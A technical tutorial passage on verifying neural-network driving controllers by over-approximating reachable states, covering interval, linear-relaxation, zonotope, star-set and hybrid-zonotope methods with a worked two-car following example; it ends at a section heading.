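# Verifying a learned driving controller among other vehicles by over-approximating its reachable states

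## What is proved: the vehicles, the controller and the reachable states

Reachability analysis is a method from control engineering for proving that a moving system never enters a dangerous state. In driving, the system is a car and the vehicles around it. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gives the car its commands. Engineers train it by trial and error in simulation or on the behaviour of another controller. The analyst starts with a range of traffic situations, computes for each later moment a set containing every situation that could develop from them, and checks whether any set includes a collision. If none does, no collision can happen during the period covered, as long as the real vehicles obey the equations and limits used in the computation.

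Control engineers used such methods for decades before neural networks were added to the control loop, but Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* that the traditional methods do not account for a network that chooses the commands. Xiang and Johnson (2018) presented an early method that does in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of the field's yearly competition, in which four software tools attempted twelve benchmark problems, one of them a cruise controller that follows another car.

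A network can be checked without any of this, one decision at a time. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead: a tool can prove that the network never chooses "forward" for any sensor noise within a stated bound. Most of the mature tools work at this level. But a controller influences the situations it faces later, and small errors can add up, so a policy that passes the check at every step may still crash. A proof about driving therefore has to treat the controller and the traffic as one system.

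### The closed loop

Let x(k) be the state at time step k: a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that suffices to compute what happens next. The whole system then follows one rule:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(o(x(k))), w(k))

The innermost term, o(x(k)), is the observation, which is the part of the state that reaches the controller. The policy π turns the observation into an action, such as an acceleration in m/s². The ego vehicle is the car that π drives. Training ends before the proof begins, so π is a fixed function. The vehicle model f takes the state, the action and a disturbance w(k), and yields the next state. The disturbance represents everything the analyst cannot predict but can bound, and the set W contains all its allowed values. Because each action changes the next observation, the combined system is called a closed loop.

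Authors write this rule in different ways. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) omit the disturbance and merge the model and policy into one function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which their software handles as a single chain of elementary operations. In *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), the next-state function returns a set with one member for every allowed disturbance. Everett and colleagues include noise in both the observation and the motion of the vehicle. The rule above also covers noise in the observation if one replaces o(x(k)) with o(x(k)) + ν(k) and counts the measurement error ν among the disturbances.

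### Reachable sets and what an over-approximation proves

The initial set X₀ contains every state in which the scenario may begin. The reachable set R(k) contains every state that the closed loop can be in at step k, over all allowed starts and all allowed disturbances. A recursion defines it:

R(0) = X₀

R(k+1) = { f(x, π(o(x)), w) : x in R(k), w in W }

The horizon N is the last step that the proof covers. The unsafe set U contains the states that count as a violation, and the system is safe up to the horizon if R(k) and U share no state for any k from 0 to N. Everett et al. and Akinwande et al. usually also require the system to reach a goal region. This is useful for a driving controller because a car that stays parked can meet the safety condition without driving anywhere.

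Nobody can compute R(k) exactly for most systems, as Xiang and Johnson note, and a neural network in the loop makes it harder. But one can compute an over-approximation, a set E(k) that contains all of R(k) and possibly more. These sets can be computed one step at a time, because if E(k) contains R(k), and E(k+1) contains every state that the loop can reach from E(k), then E(k+1) contains R(k+1). Li and colleagues do this with boxes, which are sets defined by one interval for each state variable. Their tool takes a box of current states and returns a lower and an upper limit for each variable at the next step, and the user feeds the resulting box back in.

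The proof of safety from an over-approximation takes two lines, and Xiang and Johnson state it as a lemma:

R(k) ⊆ E(k) for every k ≤ N, and E(k) ∩ U = ∅ for every k ≤ N.

Therefore R(k) ∩ U ⊆ E(k) ∩ U = ∅ for every k ≤ N.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its model holds. These two lines make this method sound. They do not require E(k) to be an accurate estimate, so a very large E(k) is just as valid, though it is more likely to overlap U.

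A system may be safe even if its computed reachable set overlaps the unsafe set. Suppose that the true gaps between two cars at some step range from 6 to 9 m, the computed interval runs from 4 to 10 m, and any gap below 5 m is unsafe. The computed interval overlaps the unsafe set only because the over-approximation includes gaps between 4 and 5 m that never occur. If the true range were 4.5 to 9 m, the computed interval could be the same, but the violation would be real. The overlap therefore doesn't show whether the system is unsafe. This is the only reason tightness matters. According to Everett and colleagues, tight sets lower the chance that a proof fails for a system that meets its specification.

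The one exception is when E(k) lies entirely inside U. R(k) then lies inside U too, so every run violates the requirement. Marzari and colleagues define a violation as this kind of containment, applied to a network's outputs. With an over-approximation, containment is sufficient to prove a violation but not necessary, because the requirement is also violated if just one run among millions violates it, and most of E(k) then lies outside U.

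### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verification attempt ends in one of three verdicts, which Li and colleagues' software prints as status words. "Verified" means the over-approximations do not intersect the unsafe set at any step up to the horizon. "Falsified" means someone has found an actual run, with an allowed start and allowed disturbances, that enters the unsafe set. "Unknown" means the over-approximation intersects the unsafe set but nobody has found such a run.

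All three verdicts occur in the results that Sasaki and colleagues report for CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich. Of 23 problem instances, CORA verified 14, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. It verified the cruise controller in about three seconds and falsified an instance with a model airplane. One of the unknown instances was a spacecraft that must keep to a speed limit while it docks. Its simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew explosively with time until it was useless. The unknown verdict leaves open whether the docking controller is dangerous, so it is not a mild form of "falsified".

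Simulation can prove a controller unsafe by finding one bad run, but it can't prove the controller safe. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call the search for bad runs falsification and class it among the validation methods that find bugs but give no guarantee when they find none. An initial set with any width contains infinitely many starting states, so a finite number of runs leaves almost all of them untried. With two uncertain starting values and two uncertain disturbances, a grid of 100 values for each needs 100 million runs and still leaves space between the grid points.

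Even a counterexample needs checking when the vehicle model is a differential equation, because an ordinary simulator solves the equation only approximately. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds because, as its developers write in the competition report, "simulations are not sound". When the model is already a step-by-step formula, as in the two-car example below, ordinary arithmetic is enough.

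Simulated runs can also be used to check the verifier. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, plotted 100 random runs of a cruise-control problem over their computed boxes, and all 100 lay inside. A run outside the boxes would have exposed an error in the software or its inputs. The result is mild evidence that the boxes are right, but it adds nothing to the proof of safety.

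### Where the width of the set comes from

Suppose the analyst knows the starting state exactly, the policy is fixed, and there is no disturbance. Then R(0) is one point, the rule gives exactly one next state, and R(k) is a single point for every k. The reachable set is a trajectory, and simulating it in exact arithmetic is a complete proof. A neural network adds no uncertainty, however opaque its weights are, because it returns the same output for the same input unless its designers have it draw actions at random.

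So the width must come from other sources. One is measurement error. For example, a sensor may report a gap of 20 m when the true gap is between 19 and 21 m, which widens the initial set and also disturbs what the controller receives at every later step. Another source is wind, slope, tyre grip and whatever else the vehicle model leaves out. Everett and colleagues require only a known lower and upper limit for each of these errors, not probabilities. The last source, often the largest in traffic, is the choices of other drivers, for which it is much less obvious what limits one may assume.

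An aviation benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues include shows how much the verdict depends on those limits. Networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may answer each advisory with one of several accelerations. For one initial descent rate, CORA verified the system on the assumption that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but falsified it on the assumption that the pilot picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The networks and the starting altitudes were the same in both runs. A verdict therefore applies to the controller and W together, and it means little when quoted without W.

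### Stating a driving problem

Before any computation, someone has to choose f, o, X₀ and U, and different choices make different theorems.

The simplest vehicle model is a point mass that moves along a lane and reaches its commanded acceleration at once. In the cruise-control benchmark, the vehicle's actual acceleration α follows the commanded value α_c with a delay, according to dα/dt = −2α + 2α_c − μv², where v is speed and the last term is air drag. The delay has a time constant of half a second, which is long when the car ahead is braking.

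Once steering matters, the model needs a heading. The benchmark set includes a "unicycle" car, with dx/dt = v cos θ and dy/dt = v sin θ for the position, while the controller sets the rates of change of the heading θ and the speed v directly. A vehicle of that kind can spin on the spot. The kinematic bicycle model removes this flaw by merging each pair of wheels into one and tying the turn to the speed:

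dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ, dv/dt = a

Here (x, y) is the middle of the rear axle, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. At 10 m/s, with L = 2.7 m and δ = 0.1 radians, the heading changes by about 0.37 radians per second. The model still assumes that the tyres never slip sideways, which is reasonable in gentle driving but wrong in an emergency swerve. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) generates training data using more precise vehicle dynamics than such kinematic models. The data are used to train a second network that predicts the reachable set directly, which saves computing time on the road. A predicted set supports a proof only if somebody shows separately that it contains the true reachable set.

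A second choice is between absolute coordinates, which give each car its own position and speed, and relative ones, which keep only the differences. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) models car-following with two variables, relative distance and relative velocity, behind a lead car of constant speed. With fewer variables, the reachable sets take less computation and are often tighter. Xiang and colleagues instead compute a set for each car and subtract to get the gap. The smallest gap then pairs the lead car's rearmost position with the ego car's foremost position, even where no single run produces both. But the relative form omits the ego car's speed, so it cannot express drag, a stopped car, or a required gap that grows with speed.

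The observation o often omits part of the state. In both cruise-control studies, the network receives five numbers: the driver's set speed, the desired time gap, the ego speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. It does not receive the lead car's acceleration, so the lead car's braking affects the network's input only through the changes in speed and distance that follow.

The control period is the time between two decisions. A real controller measures, computes an action and holds it until the next decision. immrax, another tool in the 2026 competition, supports only a controller that reacts continuously, so its results concern a slightly different closed loop from the one in the benchmark description. Checking for collisions only at each time step proves safety only at those steps. Two cars crossing at a junction can collide between steps and still be clear of each other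 at both, because at 10 m/s a car covers 5 m in half a second, more than its own length. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by computing reachable sets for whole intervals of time.

A wider initial set makes the theorem stronger but the proof harder. CORA's "verified" result for one benchmark, a pole balancing on a cart, holds only for an initial set that CORA's developers shrank to 40 per cent of the specified width in each of four dimensions, leaving 2.6 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues say so openly, but in a table of results only an asterisk distinguishes this entry from the others. The two published versions of the cruise-control problem differ in their initial sets and in other respects, but in both the lead car receives a braking command of −2 m/s² and the proof covers the next five seconds.

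| | Xiang and colleagues | Sasaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 layers of 20 neurons | 5 layers of 20 neurons |
| Control period | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Initial gap | 83 to 86 m | 79 to 100 m |
| Initial relative speed (lead minus ego) | −0.2 to 0.2 m/s | 1.8 to 2.2 m/s |
| Drag coefficient μ | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Required gap | 10 m + 1.4 s × ego speed | 10 m + 1.4 s × ego speed |

The newer version allows a much wider range of gaps, but it starts with the lead car pulling away, which makes the first moments easier. At 30 m/s, drag reduces the commanded acceleration by about 0.45 m/s² with the larger coefficient and by a tenth of that with the smaller one. Both versions fix the lead car's braking command, so all the width of the reachable set comes from the initial set.

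The last choice is the unsafe set, which, if it is to mean a collision, consists of the states in which the outlines of two vehicles overlap. This set is awkward to compute with when the outlines are rectangles at arbitrary angles, so analysts often replace each car with a simpler shape. This is sound as long as the shape covers the whole car, but it can be far too cautious. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide fits into a disc of radius 2.42 m, and two such discs overlap whenever their centres are less than 4.85 m apart, so cars side by side in neighbouring lanes 3.5 m wide would count as crashed. Three discs of radius 1.17 m along the length of each car cover the same outline and avoid this false collision. Where the other object stands still, the unsafe set can be a box of positions, with any heading and any speed, as in a robot navigation benchmark in the competition. Akinwande and colleagues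 let the unsafe set change from step to step, which suits an obstacle that moves along a path fixed in advance.

In a single lane, a minimum gap serves the same purpose with one inequality. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* sets the minimum at zero, so a violation is a rear-end collision. The cruise-control benchmark requires 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel, or 52 m at 30 m/s, so a violation there may only mean that the car is following too closely. The meaning of the limit also depends on whether the distance is measured between the cars' bumpers or their centres, because the centres are still a car length apart when the bumpers touch.

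### The two-car example

A small problem can carry the methods in the rest of the subject, with numbers that one can check by hand. An ego vehicle follows a lead car in one lane. The state consists of the gap g in metres and the relative speed r in m/s, lead minus ego, so that a negative r means that the gap is closing. One step lasts 0.5 s:

g' = g + 0.5r

r' = r + 0.5(a_lead − a)

The prime marks the value at the next step, a is the ego vehicle's acceleration and a_lead that of the lead car. The policy receives g and r without measurement error and is a neural network with two neurons:

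a = −2 + ReLU(z + 2) − ReLU(z − 2), with z = 0.2(g − 20) + 0.8r

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of such networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For z below −2, both neurons return zero, and a = −2. For z between −2 and 2, only the first is active, and a = z. Above 2, the second neuron cancels any further increase in the first, and a = 2. The network therefore computes z and limits it to the range from −2 to 2 m/s². The target gap is 20 m, and the car speeds up when the gap is larger or opening and brakes when it is smaller or closing.

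The initial set is the box with g in [19, 21] and r in [−1, 1]. The disturbance w is the lead vehicle's acceleration a_lead, which its driver may choose anew at each step from [−1, 0], ranging from moderate braking to steady speed. The gap must stay at least 17.8 m over a horizon of two steps, or one second, so U contains every state with g < 17.8. The threshold is deliberately high enough that the proof fails with a loose over-approximation but succeeds with a tighter one. It does not represent a collision distance.

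If the cars start at exactly g = 20 and r = 0, and the lead car holds its speed, then z = 0 and a = 0, and the state never changes. If the lead driver can brake instead, the gap is still 20 m after one step, but r can be anything from −0.5 to 0. After two steps the gap can be anything from 19.75 to 20 m, and all of that range comes from the lead driver's choice.

For the full problem, a natural guess at the worst case is the smallest initial gap, the fastest initial closing speed and constant braking by the lead car:

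| Step | Gap g (m) | Relative speed r (m/s) | Ego acceleration a (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.000 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 18.500 | −1.00 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 18.000 | −0.95 | −1.16 |
| 3 | 17.525 | −0.87 | −1.19 |

At step 2 of this simulated run, the gap is 18.0 m, which is 0.2 m above the threshold. One simulation does not verify the requirement, because a different start or intermittent braking might produce a smaller gap. Ruling that out for every case at once requires a reachable set. At step 3 of the same run the gap falls to 17.525 m, which falsifies the requirement for a three-step horizon. With the same controller and threshold, a requirement that may be provable for two steps is false when the horizon is half a second longer. This is why researchers are interested in proofs without a time limit, which need different tools.

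A proof for the two-car example covers only these two equations, which simplify how real cars move. The update g' = g + 0.5r treats the relative speed as constant during the step. This is forward Euler integration, which Sasaki and colleagues also use to obtain the discrete-time versions of their benchmarks. If the two accelerations are constant over the half second, the true gap differs from the computed one by 0.125(a_lead − a). The difference can reach 0.375 m in a single step, when the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² while the lead car brakes at 1 m/s², and that is more than the 0.2 m to spare in the table. The relative coordinates also don't prevent a car's speed from falling below zero, so the model makes sense only if both cars begin at 2 m/s or more, fast enough not to stop within the second. Applying the proof to two real cars would require a margin for the difference between the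 model and their actual motion.

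## Bounding the controller's output over a set of states

To carry a set of states forward by one step, the analyst has to account for every action the controller could take from any state in that set. A verifier therefore computes bounds on the controller's output that hold for the whole set.

For the initial set of the two-car example this is easy. Write the policy as a = −2 + p − q, with p = ReLU(z + 2) and q = ReLU(z − 2). With g in [19, 21] and r in [−1, 1], z lies in [−1, 1]. The input of p is then always positive and the input of q always negative, so a = z exactly. The difficulty starts with a wider set, such as g in [15, 25] and r in [−2, 2]:

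z lies in 0.2 × [−5, 5] + 0.8 × [−2, 2] = [−2.6, 2.6]

The input of p now ranges from −0.6 to 4.6, and the input of q from −4.6 to 0.6. Each neuron is on in some of these states and off in others, which makes it undecided, or "unstable" in much of the literature. The true range of a on this set is [−2, 2], because the policy limits z to those values. The methods below differ in how close their bounds are to this range.

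### Why an exact answer is costly

A ReLU network is a linear function once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, so it divides the set of states into pieces and applies one linear function on each. The two-car policy has three pieces, with a = −2, a = z and a = 2. The fourth combination, q on and p off, is impossible because z would have to be both above 2 and below −2.

n undecided neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The cruise controller in the 2026 competition has five layers of 20 neurons, which allows about 10³⁰ combinations if all are undecided. Most combinations are usually impossible, but no known method always finds the possible ones without a long search.

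The question is whether any input in a given set produces an output in a given unsafe set, where linear inequalities describe both sets. A "yes" is quick to check because, given the on/off pattern, a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist) can confirm that a matching input exists. Problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly form the class NP. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and others that the question is also NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast method for every other problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems that have resisted such methods for decades. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular driving network may still be easy to verify, but this difficulty explains why most tools settle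 for an over-approximation of the output.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest over-approximation gives each neuron one interval and works through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the smallest possible value combines the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The largest value does the opposite. A ReLU then turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. In the example, p lies in [0, 4.6] and q in [0, 0.6], so

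a lies in −2 + [0, 4.6] − [0, 0.6] = [−2.6, 2.6]

This takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice, however many neurons are undecided, but it loses every link between neurons. The upper bound of 2.6 requires p = 4.6, which happens only at z = 2.6, and q = 0, which happens only when z is at most 2, so no state satisfies both.

This loss grows as networks get deeper. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, tested whether changes in brightness and contrast could alter the answer of a six-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. Interval arithmetic could not prove that the answer stayed the same for any of 60 digits, over any positive fraction of the allowed change. Methods that recorded how the neurons vary together proved this over some positive fraction for every digit. Intervals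 are still useful as a first pass because they show, with little computation, which neurons are decided.

### Linear relaxation: CROWN and α-CROWN

Linear relaxation replaces the bent graph of each undecided neuron with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the input s lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α between 0 and 1. It never rises above the graph, because αs is at most s when s is positive and at most zero when s is negative.

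CROWN, a method from 2018, applies these lines backwards from the output. To bound the action from above, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the state variables remain. In the two-car policy, p has a positive coefficient and q a negative one:

p ≤ 4.6(z + 2 + 0.6)/5.2 = (23/26)(z + 2.6)

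q ≥ α(z − 2)

a = −2 + p − q ≤ 0.3 + 2α + (23/26 − α)z

The largest value of the right-hand side for z in [−2.6, 2.6] is 0.3 + 2α + 2.6 |23/26 − α|. Three slopes give:

α = 0: 0.3 + 2.3 = 2.6

α = 1: 0.3 + 2 + 0.3 = 2.6

α = 23/26: 0.3 + 46/26 ≈ 2.07

CROWN's usual rule picks slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. For q that is 0, so on this example CROWN's upper bound is no better than the interval bound. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. Here the upper bound is 2.6 − 0.6α up to α = 23/26 and 4.6α − 2 beyond it, so the search should settle at α = 23/26, where the bound is about 2.07. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early only makes the bound looser. By symmetry, a slope of 3/26 for p gives a lower bound of −2.07.

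CROWN needs l and u for every neuron before it can construct the lines. It usually finds them by running the same backward calculation for each layer, so the number of layer-by-layer steps grows roughly with the square of the depth. α-CROWN repeats much of this at every step of the search. Both methods avoid the exponential growth in computation that comes with solving the problem exactly.

These methods are useful in a closed loop because the bound is a function of the state. With α = 0, the formula above becomes a ≤ 0.3 + 0.177(g − 20) + 0.708r, which preserves the fact that the ego vehicle accelerates less when the gap is closing. With α = 23/26, the coefficient of z is zero, so the bound is 2.07 for all values of g and r.

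The slope that gives the lowest maximum acceleration can be a poor choice for bounding the next state. Suppose the lead vehicle brakes at 1 m/s². The lowest true relative speed after one step is −2.2 m/s, which occurs at r = −2 and g = 25, where a = −0.6. The constant bound allows the ego vehicle to accelerate at 2.07 m/s² in that state, so it gives −3.535 m/s. The bound with α = 0 gives −2.385 m/s, although its maximum for a is worse. An analyst should therefore tune the slopes for the quantity in the safety requirement. Li and colleagues make this possible by merging the vehicle model and the policy into one function, so the optimiser can work on the next state directly.

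No slope brings the upper bound on a below 2.07. At z = 2 the true value of p is 4, but its upper line allows 4.069, and q cannot be negative. Removing the last 0.07 requires handling p's on and off cases separately, or using a relaxation that treats several neurons together, such as a semidefinite one.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope records the links between variables through shared factors. The wide set is g = 20 + 5e₁ and r = 2e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each range over [−1, 1]. Then z = e₁ + 1.6e₂. Weighted sums are exact in this form, because they only add and scale the coefficients. An undecided ReLU adds a new factor e′:

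ReLU(s) = λs + δ + δe′, with λ = u/(u − l) and δ = −λl/2

This is a sloping band just wide enough to contain the graph. For p, λ is 23/26, for q it is 3/26, and δ is 0.265 for both. The constants cancel in the sum, which leaves

a = 0.769e₁ + 1.231e₂ + 0.265e₃ − 0.265e₄

The range of a is ±2.531, the sum of the absolute coefficients. This is looser than α-CROWN's 2.07 because the band's upper and lower edges have the same slope. But the coefficients of e₁ and e₂ still show how the action varies with the gap and the relative speed, and every later calculation can use the same expression. Each undecided neuron adds one factor, so the expression grows with each layer and step, and tools merge small terms to keep it manageable.

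A star set also allows linear constraints that involve several factors, such as e₁ + 1.6e₂ ≤ 2. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, use such constraints to compute the output of a ReLU network exactly. At each undecided neuron, they split the star into a part where the neuron's input is positive and a part where it is negative. They leave the first part unchanged and set that neuron's coordinate to zero in the second. The two-car policy yields three stars, one for each linear piece, and the range of a is exactly [−2, 2]. However, the number of stars can double at every undecided neuron, and each star then starts its own list of stars at the next time step.

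A cheaper option is to leave the star whole and enclose the graph of each undecided ReLU in a triangle, whose sides are the upper line and the two lower lines of slope 0 and 1. This adds one factor and three constraints per neuron. It keeps all the choices of α at once, so the same star gives both the better bound on a and the better bound on the next relative speed. Each of these bounds costs a linear program. The results for the wide set, again with the lead vehicle braking at 1 m/s², are:

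| Method | Upper bound on a (m/s²) | Lower bound on next r (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.600 | −3.800 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | 2.600 | −2.385 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 23/26 | 2.070 | −3.535 |
| Zonotope | 2.531 | −2.535 |
| Star set with triangles | 2.070 | −2.385 |
| Exact stars | 2.000 | −2.200 |

Tran and colleagues tested how much these links matter on an emergency-braking system. A car travelling at about 25 m/s detects a stationary vehicle about 97 m ahead, and a network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons sets how hard the car brakes. Another network, with 80 neurons, converts the brake command and the car's speed into an acceleration. Methods based on intervals or ordinary polyhedra treated the command and the speed as independent, and their errors grew very large after two steps of 1/15 s, while exact stars stayed usable for all 50 steps.

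The faster variant of the method encloses all the stars in a single box after every step. This discards the links between position and speed from one step to the next, yet the error stayed close to zero for 45 steps, and the computation took about an eighth of the time. So in this system, the link between command and speed within a single step mattered most. The vehicle model was linear and had only two state variables, so the boxes might cause more error for a car that also steers.

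### Polynomial zonotopes for curved activations

Many controllers use smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) or the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Their graphs have no straight pieces, so splitting at zero gives no exact answer. Polynomial zonotopes fit these curves better because they allow powers and products of factors, such as e₁² or e₁e₂. They can describe the curve (e₁, e₁²) exactly, which no zonotope or star can do.

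In the definition of a polynomial zonotope that Xie and Alanwar use, some generators multiply products of shared factors, and the rest form an ordinary zonotope that holds the accumulated errors. Sums and products are exact. At each sigmoid or tanh, the verifier replaces the function with a polynomial and adds an interval that covers the largest difference between the two. The representation can become large. Ten factors allow 286 different terms of degree three or less, so tools regularly have to discard or merge terms, and each reduction makes the over-approximation looser.

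Most tools take that polynomial from a Taylor series, which matches the function very closely at the centre of the interval but can be very inaccurate far from it. On [−4, 4], the Taylor polynomial of degree 10 for the sigmoid is wrong by up to 3.46, although the function's values lie between 0 and 1. A higher degree makes this worse, because the series converges only within π of the centre. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree matches the function at points spread over the whole interval, and its largest error is 0.00044.

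The gain in closed loops is much smaller. Xie and Alanwar measured how far they could widen the initial set before each method failed. On TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating weight has to stop a cart from oscillating, degree-4 Chebyshev polynomials allowed an initial set 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide as degree-4 Taylor polynomials did. On adaptive cruise control with a tanh network, the set could be only 1.05 times as wide. There was no gain with a ReLU controller, and on single ReLU layers the Chebyshev version did slightly worse. At the initial sets that the benchmarks prescribe, the two versions' results agreed to eight digits, and both versions proved the same requirements.

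On two other systems, neither a vehicle, the change turned an unknown verdict into a proof when the initial set was near the limit. The comparison seems careful, since Xie and Alanwar report that their gains shrank from ratios of 1.33–1.38 in early closed-loop runs to 1.09–1.22 after they gave the Taylor version tighter error bounds. For car-following, though, the choice of polynomial has so far made little difference.

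### Exact images with hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope describes all the pieces of a ReLU network's output in one object instead of a list. Besides the usual factors between −1 and 1, it has binary factors that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that relate the two kinds. Each binary factor indicates whether one neuron is on or off.

In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) represent the exact output set as a hybrid zonotope, to which each neuron adds four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations. The cruise controller with 100 neurons would need 400 continuous factors, 100 binary factors and 300 equations, whereas a list of stars could in principle run to 10³⁰ entries.

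Checking whether the set touches an unsafe region can again take exponential time. It requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables may take only discrete values, and this problem is NP-complete. Chung and Kousik tested networks with up to 240 neurons. To repair controllers as well as check them, they compute the smallest factor by which the input set can be scaled while its output still touches the unsafe region, and train the network to increase that factor. Once the factor exceeds 1, the output of the original set does not touch the unsafe region.

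An analyst can also treat only some neurons exactly. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) first run CROWN to find the undecided neurons, since decided ones need no binary factor. They then limit the number of binary factors, assign them to the neurons with the largest triangles (by area, −lu/2), and relax the rest. Raising the limit never loosens the set, and the set is exact once the limit reaches the number of undecided neurons.

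The two-car policy shows a weakness in that ranking, which ties p and q because each has a triangle of area 0.6 × 4.6/2 = 1.38. Treating p exactly lowers the upper bound on a from 2.07 to 2 and leaves the lower bound at −2.07, while treating q exactly tightens only the lower bound. If the danger is that the car accelerates too much, only p is worth a binary factor. Zhang and Xu note that other ranking rules would work in their method.

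### Controllers with memory

So far the action has depended only on the present observation. A recurrent network also keeps a memory h, which it updates at every step:

h(k) = ReLU(W_h h(k−1) + W_x x(k) + b)

W_h and W_x are weight matrices and b is a vector of constants. A car-following network that receives only the gap as input could use the memory h to estimate how fast the gap is closing. But two cars with the same gap and relative speed may then act differently because their pasts differ, so the state must include h.

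Bounding the memory h in a separate box is sound but loose, because it pairs the memory from one run with the position from another. An older method copies the network once per time step and verifies the copies as one large network without memory, which quickly becomes too big. Zhang and Xu instead describe the memory and the current state with hybrid zonotopes that share their factors and equations, so both always come from the same start.

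Zhang and Xu tried this on two carts joined by springs and dampers. The controller had eight memory units, and another recurrent network with four units modelled the carts. The cumulative number of undecided neurons rose from three at step 2 to nine at step 5, so nine binary factors gave exact sets for all these steps. Two factors gave larger sets that visibly contain the exact ones. They report neither volumes nor run times, so it is hard to judge how the method would perform on a controller of realistic size.

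The sets in this test are exact for the network that imitates the carts, but that network only approximates the carts. The method also assumes that the memory starts empty. A proof about a car that has already been driving for a minute would need a set of possible starting memories, and Zhang and Xu say the method is easy to extend in this way.

### Policies that choose among discrete actions

Some policies choose from a short list of actions, such as brake, keep speed or accelerate. The network scores each action, and the car carries out the one with the best score. The verifier keeps every action that could score best for some state in the set and computes the states each one could lead to, because averaging the actions or bounding them with an interval would make little sense.

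Suppose a discrete version of the two-car policy brakes at 2 m/s² when z is below −1, accelerates at 2 m/s² when z is above 1, and otherwise keeps its speed. On the initial set, it always keeps its speed. On the wide set, all three actions are possible, so the set splits into three branches. If every branch split this way at each step, there would be 9 branches after two steps and 59,049 after ten.

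The branches are tighter if the verifier first restricts the set for each action to the states where the controller chooses that action. Since 0.2(g − 20) is at most 1 on the wide set, z can exceed 1 only if r is positive, so this policy accelerates only when the gap is growing. With this restriction, if the lead vehicle brakes at 1 m/s², the relative speed after acceleration stays above −1.5 m/s. Applying the same action to the whole set would give a lower bound of −3.5 m/s. Star sets suit this step because cutting one along a linear boundary leaves another star set.

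Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, stop the branches from multiplying by dividing the state space into a fixed grid of cells. For each reachable cell, a verification tool finds every action the controller could choose there. They then compute where each action leads and mark every cell that the result touches. Branches that arrive in the same cell merge, so the number of reachable cells can never exceed the number of cells in the grid. However, each step expands the set to whole cells, which can add states the system cannot reach.

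They applied this to the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The grid had 341,523 cells, and a tool called ReluVal found 344,127 possible pairs of cell and action, so fewer than 1 per cent of the cells allowed more than one action. They used the resulting sets to prove that the car reaches the top from every starting position and speed in the allowed range, even when disturbances change its drive by up to a quarter of full power.

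The alternative of testing 100 random states in each cell missed one of those actions, so a proof based on the samples would have omitted a possible branch and been unsound. Reluplex, another verification tool, reported three extra actions because its numerical tolerance included states just outside the cell. Extra actions can make the sets larger than necessary, but they cannot cause the proof to miss a danger.

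How the verifier compares the scores also affects how many branches it keeps. If accelerating always scores 0.5 more than keeping speed, but both scores vary by 3 over the set, their separate intervals overlap, and the verifier keeps an action that the policy never takes. The verifier can avoid this by bounding the difference between the scores.

The grid itself adds error when the car moves slowly. If the set computed as reachable from a cell overlaps that same cell, the cell stays marked as reachable forever, even if every real car leaves it. Julian and Kochenderfer split such cells until this no longer happened, which made the grid very fine where the car moves slowly. This was practical with two state variables, which give 10,000 cells at 100 divisions per variable. Two cars that each have a position in the plane, a heading and a speed have eight variables, which give 10¹⁶ cells at the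 same resolution.

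## Carrying the set forward in time

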